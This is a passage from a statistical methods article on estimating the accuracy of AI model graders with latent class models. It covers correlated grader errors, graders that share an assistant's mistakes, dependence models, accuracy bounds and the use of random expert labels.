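
The answer meets four of the five items, but its chance of being correct is only 0.28/1.28, or 22%. These weights have a clearer basis than points an expert assigns by feel. However, each item multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which adds a fixed amount to the log odds. The score is therefore still additive and can't represent a rule such as "either medicine, but not both".

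Like "quality" in an item response model, the hidden state may represent something other than correctness. If long answers meet more items, the model may divide the answers into thorough and brief ones, and the ibuprofen item may be only weakly related to an answer's group. Items with similar wording make this worse. Lee and Gu (2026) note in *Beyond Local Independence* that survey questions on one topic often stay correlated within a group, and that ignoring this can put respondents in the wrong group.

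This approach needs many answers scored against the same rubric. It also can't distinguish flaws in the answers from mistakes by the grader. If the grader marks an item as met in only 70% of correct answers, the answers may often leave the point out, or the grader may often overlook it.

Claims taken from the answers can't replace rubric items directly, because the third claim in one answer doesn't correspond to the third claim in another. An evaluator could instead assume that every claim in a correct answer has the same chance of passing, and that every claim in an incorrect answer has the same lower chance. The model then needs only the number of passes in each answer, and answers can differ in length if each has at least three claims. But this assumes that the chance of passing doesn't depend on length, and longer answers tend to be less precise. It also assumes that the claims within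 an answer are independent once its correctness is known, which is false if one misunderstanding can make several claims wrong.

### When graders don't judge the same claims

Graders can serve as tests only if they judge the same units. Pullin and colleagues show that Dawid and Skene's model can handle a grader who skips some claims, because the likelihood for each claim then includes only the graders who gave a verdict. But the model can't handle graders who each split the answer differently. One might treat "Paracetamol is safe to take with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain" as a single claim, while another splits it into two.

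The simplest solution is to split each answer once and give every grader the same list. Any mistake the splitter makes then affects all the graders. If it drops the phrase "for longer than a few days" from the claim about paracetamol tablets, the graders may all fail that claim, and their agreement will raise the model's estimate of the probability that the answer was wrong.

Whole sentences avoid that problem because everyone gets the same ones. *DeepFact* (2026) uses them to check research reports, partly to avoid the noise from imperfect splitting. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. A sentence with four true claims and one false one therefore counts as false, and the resulting estimate is the share of sentences that are true.

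If the graders have already made separate lists, the evaluator can match claims with the same meaning. The accuracy estimates change little if some matches are wrong. Suppose 80% of claims are true and one in ten matched groups actually contains three unrelated claims. The estimates for the three accuracies in the earlier example would then be about 89%, 79% and 69%, instead of 90%, 80% and 70%.

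Claims that some graders extract and others don't are a bigger problem. If a grader didn't extract a claim, the evaluator should record a missing verdict rather than a "no", because the grader hasn't judged the claim false. Dropping all such claims would leave mainly the ones that every grader extracts, which are probably the plainest, and the graders may be less accurate on the rest.

Another option is to combine each grader's verdicts on individual claims into one verdict on the whole answer, for instance by failing the answer if any claim is false. The graders' verdicts can then be compared even if their lists of claims differ. But *MedSNIP* (2026), which compared fine and coarse units in medical fact-checking, found that the rule for combining verdicts can change which unit size looks better. Failing an answer for one false claim also makes a grader's error rate depend on how many claims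 it lists, since each extra claim is another chance to fail a correct answer by mistake.

### Assisted and unassisted writers as two populations

Hui and Walter's method needs only two graders, but it requires the two populations to differ in true accuracy. In an experiment on AI assistance, the answers written with and without AI could serve as the two populations, but the experiment is usually meant to find out whether their accuracy differs. If the AI makes no difference to accuracy, the data can't determine the graders' error rates.

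The assumption of equal error rates is even harder to defend. Walter and Irwig give the example of breast screening, where error rates may change with age because breast tissue changes. Similarly, AI help can make false claims more fluent and harder to catch. An AI grader may also favour text from its own model. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that such differences bias the comparison regardless of the grader's overall accuracy.

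Suppose that half of the claims are true in both groups, so the AI doesn't help. Graders A and B have specificities of 0.8 and 0.7 on unassisted answers, as in the earlier example, but only 0.5 and 0.4 on the more fluent assisted ones. Their sensitivities stay at 0.9 and 0.8. Both graders then pass 55% of unassisted claims and 70% of assisted ones, a false gain of 15 points. Hui and Walter's method would estimate that 73% of unassisted claims and 95% of assisted ones are true, which increases the false gain to 22 points. Nothing in the output would look wrong, because the estimates fit the data exactly.

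If the error rates are equal, an evaluator who only wants to know which group is more accurate doesn't need the method. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that the raw pass rates from one yes-or-no judge that is better than chance will then rank candidates correctly. For judges that treat only their own model's answers differently, their proof requires at least two judges and four candidates, but an experiment with one assisted and one unassisted group has only two candidates.

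Adding a third grader is a better solution. Three graders provide seven numbers for seven unknowns within each group, so the evaluator can fit the model to assisted and unassisted answers separately. This works even if the error rates differ between the groups or the true rates are equal. The graders' errors must still be independent within each group, and no grader should come from the same model family as the assistant.

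### Uses so far

No published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to the claims or rubric items of long answers. The closest applications are to verdicts on whole answers or other texts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* used repeated verdicts on whether a response matched a reference answer, and included at most one response per question to keep the items independent. *FUSE* (2026) combines several AI verifiers without labelled data and outperformed Dawid and Skene's method in its own tests.

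*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to programmers' comments about AI use, with only two AI graders and one population. It used 400 human-labelled cases to set the starting values. Two graders alone aren't enough to determine the error rates, so the results must depend heavily on those labels and on the study's prior assumption that the graders were mostly right.

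Work on claims and rubric items has used simpler rules. *EdgeJury* (2026) checks each claim in an answer against answers from several models. It calls the claim consistent if at least three support it and none contradicts it, without estimating how reliable each model is. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) adds up yes-or-no checks on different aspects of an answer, all with equal weight. *Rubricon* (2026) compares AI graders with experts, which is the more usual practice, on more than 3,400 pairs of an answer and a rubric item.

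The data for a latent class model would be easy to collect. The software that Rao and Callison-Burch built can already send the same rubric items to three models from different companies, and the latent class model needs only their verdicts on those items.

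## What correlated verdicts do to the estimates, and the repairs

Because a latent class model infers accuracy from agreement, it mistakes shared errors for evidence that the graders are right.

### Two graders that always agree

Suppose graders A, B and C are each right about 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones. A and B are copies of one model and always give the same verdict, while C errs independently. A and B agree on every claim, and each agrees with C on 68% of claims (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The equations for Youden's J become

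- J_A × J_B = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1
- J_A × J_C = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
- J_B × J_C = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36

The solution is J_A = J_B = 1 and J_C = 0.36, so the model reports accuracies of 100%, 100% and 68%.

The model fits the verdicts perfectly, because they would look the same if A and B were always right and C were right 68% of the time. It treats A's verdicts as the truth and counts every disagreement as C's error, even when C is right. The estimated share of true claims is also wrong. If 90% of the claims are true, A and B pass 74% of all claims, and the model's estimate is 74%.

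Partly correlated errors also distort the estimates. If the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the two agree on 84% of claims, and the model estimates accuracies of 91%, 91% and 72%.

### Ten rubric items that are really five

Correlated items cause a similar problem when the hidden state is whether the whole answer is correct. Suppose correct answers meet each of ten items 80% of the time and incorrect answers meet each one 40% of the time. Before grading, an answer is as likely to be correct as not. It then meets eight items and fails two. If the items are independent, the odds that it is correct are

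(0.8/0.4)⁸ × (0.2/0.6)² = 256 × 0.111 = 28.4

which is a chance of 97%. But if the ten items are five duplicated pairs, the answer has really met four requirements and failed one:

(0.8/0.4)⁴ × (0.2/0.6) = 16 × 0.333 = 5.3

The chance is now 84%. Duplication also makes the model overconfident about bad answers. It gives an answer that meets only two of the ten items a 0.06% chance of being correct, when it should give 2.4%.

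### How often model graders repeat each other's mistakes

Evaluators often ask one model for the same verdict several times and combine the results. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez tested how much the repeats add. Seven openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged 250 answers to reasoning questions. People had already labelled each answer right or wrong. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 52,500 verdicts.

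On the 150 answers in the easier set, about half of which were right, verdicts from the same model had an intraclass correlation of 0.50 to 0.93. Ten repeats were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

Zhang and Martinez then fitted the standard latent class model to all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a grader passes, contained the value calculated from the human labels. The latent class model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. Graders that repeat their verdicts pass most answers either ten times or not at all, so the latent class model estimates that they almost never make mistakes.

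A majority vote doesn't solve the problem of correlated verdicts. In simulations with independent repeats, the majority of ten verdicts was correct on 99.6% of items, compared with 86.3% for a single verdict. With a correlation of 0.9 between repeats, the majority and the single verdict were each correct on 86.5% of items.

Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, but they still share many. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. On the first set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

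The nine models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A majority of independent graders with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But on two other sets, the nine models were worth only 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes, and the best single model beat the majority.

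The errors of more accurate models aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Five small models, each with two styles of prompt, gave ten verdicts worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three verdicts were worth only 1.4 independent ones.

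Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number to 3.8. The combined group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. An evaluator who maximises the effective number may therefore add weak graders.

Some of this correlation arises because certain items are hard for every grader. Shared difficulty violates conditional independence just as shared training data does.

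### When the grader shares the assistant's mistakes

An AI model that helps someone write an answer may introduce errors. A grader trained on similar data is likely to miss those errors, which can make harmful assistance look helpful.

Suppose 80% of claims are true in answers written without AI and 75% in answers written with it. Each grader passes 90% of true claims and 20% of ordinary false ones, independently of the other graders. But half of the false claims in the assisted answers are mistakes that the graders share with the assistant, and each grader passes 90% of these too.

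| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 80% | 75% |
| False claims that the graders treat as true | 0% | 12.5% |
| Pass rate of each grader | 76% | 81.3% |
| Latent class estimate of true claims | 80% | 87.5% |

The assistant lowered accuracy by 5 points, but the model's estimate is a gain of 7.5. Neither fitting the model to each group separately nor adding graders with the same blind spot prevents this error. The model fits perfectly with any number of these graders, because the hidden state that explains their verdicts is whether they treat a claim as true, rather than whether it is true.

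In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this effect in real graders. They first measured how much more often pairs of models failed the same biology and psychology questions than the questions' difficulty would predict, giving more weight to shared failures on easy questions. Three of the models then graded answers to law and business questions.

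When a grader shared more failures with the model that wrote the answers, more of the answers it accepted from that model were wrong, relative to all the answers it accepted (rank correlation 0.51). A second measure, based on how often two models chose the same wrong option, gave 0.52. On mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. The study doesn't show what causes the overlap.

Using a grader from a different company may not be enough to avoid correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

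### Warnings from diagnostic testing

Medical statisticians had already compared latent class estimates with the truth. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, used data on 666 people who took three tests for hearing impairment and whose true status was known. They fitted the standard model without using that status:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, latent class model | 84% | 76% | 90% |
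| Sensitivity, true status | 66% | 63% | 75% |
| Specificity, latent class model | 87% | 87% | 69% |
| Specificity, true status | 60% | 64% | 46% |

The model also estimated that 54% of the people had impaired hearing, when the actual figure was 42%. Of the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests, it predicted that 99% were impaired, but only 63% were.

Survey answers can distort the model's estimates in the same way. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. Of the graduates whose university records showed a D or an F, 26% denied it when asked directly. The latent class model estimated this figure at 2%, probably because people who conceal a bad grade in one answer tend to conceal it in the others.

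Spencer builds on a result that Uebersax published in 1988 to explain why the estimates are usually too favourable. The model's hidden state is fitted to account for the agreement between the tests, so the tests tend to match that state better than they match the truth.

A fourth test leaves spare data for checking the model, but the check may not show which tests are at fault. Suppose a grader D joins A, B and C from the first example. D is also right 80% of the time and errs independently, and half of the claims are true. Two explanations now fit the verdicts exactly:

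- A and B share all their errors, C and D err independently, and all four are right 80% of the time.
- A and B are always right, and C and D are each right 68% of the time and share some of their errors, with a correlation of 0.26.

More claims can't settle which is correct, because both explanations predict the same share of every pattern of verdicts.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this is a general problem. Accuracy estimates can be biased if an analyst assumes the wrong form of dependence, and with few tests the usual measures of fit may not reveal the mistake. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, analysts usually struggle to distinguish two common forms of dependence even with ten tests.

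In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes conclude that analysts must justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. Evaluators who use AI graders likewise need a clear definition of a true claim and knowledge of which models share training data, prompts or sources. Companies seldom disclose enough about training data for evaluators to know which models share it.

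### Adding a correlation parameter

For repeated verdicts from one grader, Zhang and Martinez add a single number, the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same claim. The standard model assumes that a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a 90% chance of passing each true claim every time. Their beta-binomial model gives each claim its own chance of passing. For true claims, these chances follow a beta distribution with the parameters

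sensitivity × (1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

The average chance is still 0.9, but with ρ = 0.5 most true claims have a chance close to 1 and a few have a chance close to 0. The chances for false claims follow a second beta distribution, with an average of 1 − specificity.

The new parameter changes what a unanimous result means. If the repeats were independent, this grader would fail one true claim in ten billion ten times in a row. With ρ = 0.5, it would do so for about one in 76.

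The model assumes that ρ is the same for true and false claims and that the grader is better than chance. It also needs at least five repeats, because four can fail to distinguish cases that a fifth would separate. For example, suppose half of the claims are true and the grader has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 85% and a ρ of 0.5. Four repeats can produce exactly the same results when a quarter of the claims are true and the grader has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 62% and a ρ of 0.71.

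On the easier question set, the beta-binomial intervals for false acceptance contained the true value in 90% of settings, but they averaged 53 points wide, compared with 4 points for the standard model. On the harder set, they contained the true value in 57% of settings. Most of the misses came from graders that had no reference answer and did no better than chance.

In simulations where the error rates truly summed to 25%, the model still underestimated the sum by about 10 points when ρ was 0.75 and about 19 points when ρ was 0.9. Many of the real graders had correlations in this range. The method works best when J is high and the repeats vary a good deal.

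An evaluator could apply the same model to the number of passing claims in each answer, with ρ representing misunderstandings that make several claims wrong at once. Each answer would then need at least five claims.

### Shared effects, links and blocks

Different graders have different error rates, so they need other models. One option is a shared random effect, a hidden quality of the claim that influences every grader, such as how plausible it sounds. In the version by Qu, Tan and Kutner that Spencer describes, the chance that grader j passes a true claim can be written as

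P(pass) = Φ(αⱼ + βⱼR)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R is the claim's plausibility, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. False claims have their own values of α and β. If α and β are both 1 for true claims, a grader passes 98% of the true claims that sound plausible (R = 1) and 50% of those that sound implausible (R = −1). Graders with large values of β therefore tend to fail the same true claims.

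The model assumes that R follows a normal distribution, that R is unrelated to the truth, and that the graders err independently once the truth and R are known. The assumption that R is unrelated to the truth is doubtful when R represents plausibility, because true claims probably sound more plausible on average.

A second option gives particular pairs of graders their own links. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics:

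P(verdicts) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

The first sum covers the graders and the second covers each pair of them. A high hⱼ makes grader j more likely to pass a claim, and a positive Wⱼₖ makes graders j and k more likely to pass it together. The values of h differ between true and false claims. If W is the same for both, the best verdict is a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations between graders. If W differs, whether two graders agree is also evidence of whether the claim is true.

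Ignoring correlation between graders can reverse the conclusion about a claim, even when the evaluator knows each grader's accuracy. Suppose A and B always give the same verdict and are right 80% of the time, while C is right 90% of the time. A and B pass a claim that C fails, and the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. Treating all three verdicts as independent gives odds of 4 × 4 × 1/9, or about 1.8, that the claim is true. But B's verdict adds no information to A's, so the correct odds are 4 × 1/9, or 4/9, and the claim is probably false.

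Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method with classical ones on judgements of relevance, toxicity and summaries by six models, and theirs performed better. But links are expensive to estimate. The table counts the unknowns in each model, including the share of true claims:

| Graders | Numbers in the data | Independent errors | Shared random effect | Links the same for true and false claims | Links that differ |
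|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 25 | 28 | 43 |

Having as many numbers as unknowns may not give a unique solution. The four-grader example has two solutions, even though each links only one pair of graders. An evaluator with few graders therefore has to decide in advance which ones share errors.

For long rubrics, Lee and Gu assume that the items fall into blocks, with dependence inside each block and none between blocks. For yes-or-no items, their method works as follows:

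1. Sort the answers into hidden classes, such as correct and incorrect, by their overall patterns of verdicts.
2. Within each class, estimate how strongly each pair of items correlates. Put items that correlate in the same block.
3. Estimate the detailed links inside each block.

In the ten-item example, the method should ideally find five blocks of two. But it assumes that no two items correlate almost perfectly, so the evaluator has to remove exact duplicates first. It also needs many answers and many items, because the first step sorts the answers before the method identifies which items overlap. Lee and Gu tested it on election surveys and genetic data.

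None of these models can recover information missing from the verdicts. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. Kuai and colleagues raised the combined accuracy of three graders from 84.7% with majority voting to 88.1% with weights based on accuracy alone, and accounting for shared errors raised it only to 88.2%.

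### Reporting a range

An evaluator who can't defend any model of the dependence can report bounds on the share of true claims. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate these bounds if the evaluator can guarantee a minimum sensitivity a and a minimum specificity b, for instance from earlier tests against expert labels.

Write t for the share of true claims and p for the grader's pass rate. The grader passes at least a share a of the true claims, so p ≥ at. It also fails at least a share b of the false claims, so 1 − p ≥ b(1 − t). Rearranging gives

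1 − (1 − p)/b ≤ t ≤ p/a

If a grader passes 76% of the claims, and has a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a specificity of at least 0.7, then between 66% and 89% of the claims are true. With several graders, the evaluator can calculate a range for each and keep the overlap. This works no matter how strongly the graders' errors correlate.

Unanimous verdicts can also bound the share of claims that are true. If all the graders pass 60% of the claims, and at least 95% of those are true, then at least 57% of all claims are true (0.60 × 0.95). If they all fail another 10%, and at least 90% of those are false, then at most 91% of all claims are true (1 − 0.10 × 0.90).

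Evaluators should record which model gave which verdict. In a test with three models on toxic comments, Chen and colleagues used each model's own minimum accuracy and got a range about half as wide as the one they got from the number of yes votes alone.

The minimums must hold for the answers under evaluation. In the example with shared mistakes, the graders' specificity is 0.8 on unassisted answers and 0.45 on AI-assisted ones, so a minimum of 0.7 from tests on unassisted answers would be false for the assisted ones. With valid minimums, the ranges for the two groups will often overlap, and then the evaluator can't tell whether assistance helped.

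### Having experts label a random subset

Expert labels on a random sample of claims provide information about the truth that doesn't depend on the graders. The sample has to be random because graders who all make the same mistake agree with each other, so experts who review only disputed claims won't see it. In Kohli's first set, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, and a review of disagreements would have missed all 29.

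PPI++, the correction that adjusts the experts' pass rate with the grader's verdicts on other answers, belongs to a family of methods called prediction-powered inference. These methods rely on random sampling and assume nothing about how graders err, so their estimates remain valid even if every grader shares the assistant's mistakes.

A good grader makes the labels go further. If r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts', and the grader has judged many more claims than the experts, then

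equivalent number of labels = actual labels / (1 − r²)

Suppose 80% of claims are true and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Then r² is 0.43, and 200 expert labels combined with the grader's verdicts are as informative as about 350 expert labels alone. If the specificity is only 0.2, they are as informative as 203. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed if the grader is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

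The evaluator can also add the labels to a latent class model. Zhang and Martinez labelled 10% of the answers in each of their settings. Where the grader was better than chance, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 points to 3. Where it was no better than chance, the error fell from 27 points to 4. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers made sure that the labelled subset had about the same share of correct answers as the whole sample. In a simulation with a random subset, the latent class model and prediction-powered inference were both close to unbiased, and the latent class model's estimates varied less. However, the simulation satisfied that model's assumptions about dependence.

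Labels also make a wrong assumption about dependence less harmful. Albert and Dodd studied this in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, their estimates hardly depended on the assumed form of dependence once experts had established the truth for even a small percentage of cases.

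Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference when the evaluator only wants an overall rate, and the latent class model when they also want error rates or a probability for each item. Labelling some claims does little to show which of the others are true. When J was about 0.16, the model ranked the unlabelled answers no better with half of the answers labelled than with no labels.

When labels are limited, it is usually best to label one randomly chosen claim from each of many long answers. This avoids the correlation between claims in the same answer, and the share of sampled claims that are true estimates the average share of true claims per answer. Because experts disagree, a second expert should judge at least some of the claims.

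In the example where assistance lowers accuracy by 5 points, PPI++ with one grader and a separate sample of 200 labels from each group would on average give the true loss instead of the false gain of 7.5 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, so a 5-point loss could still be due to chance. With 400 labels per group, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points.
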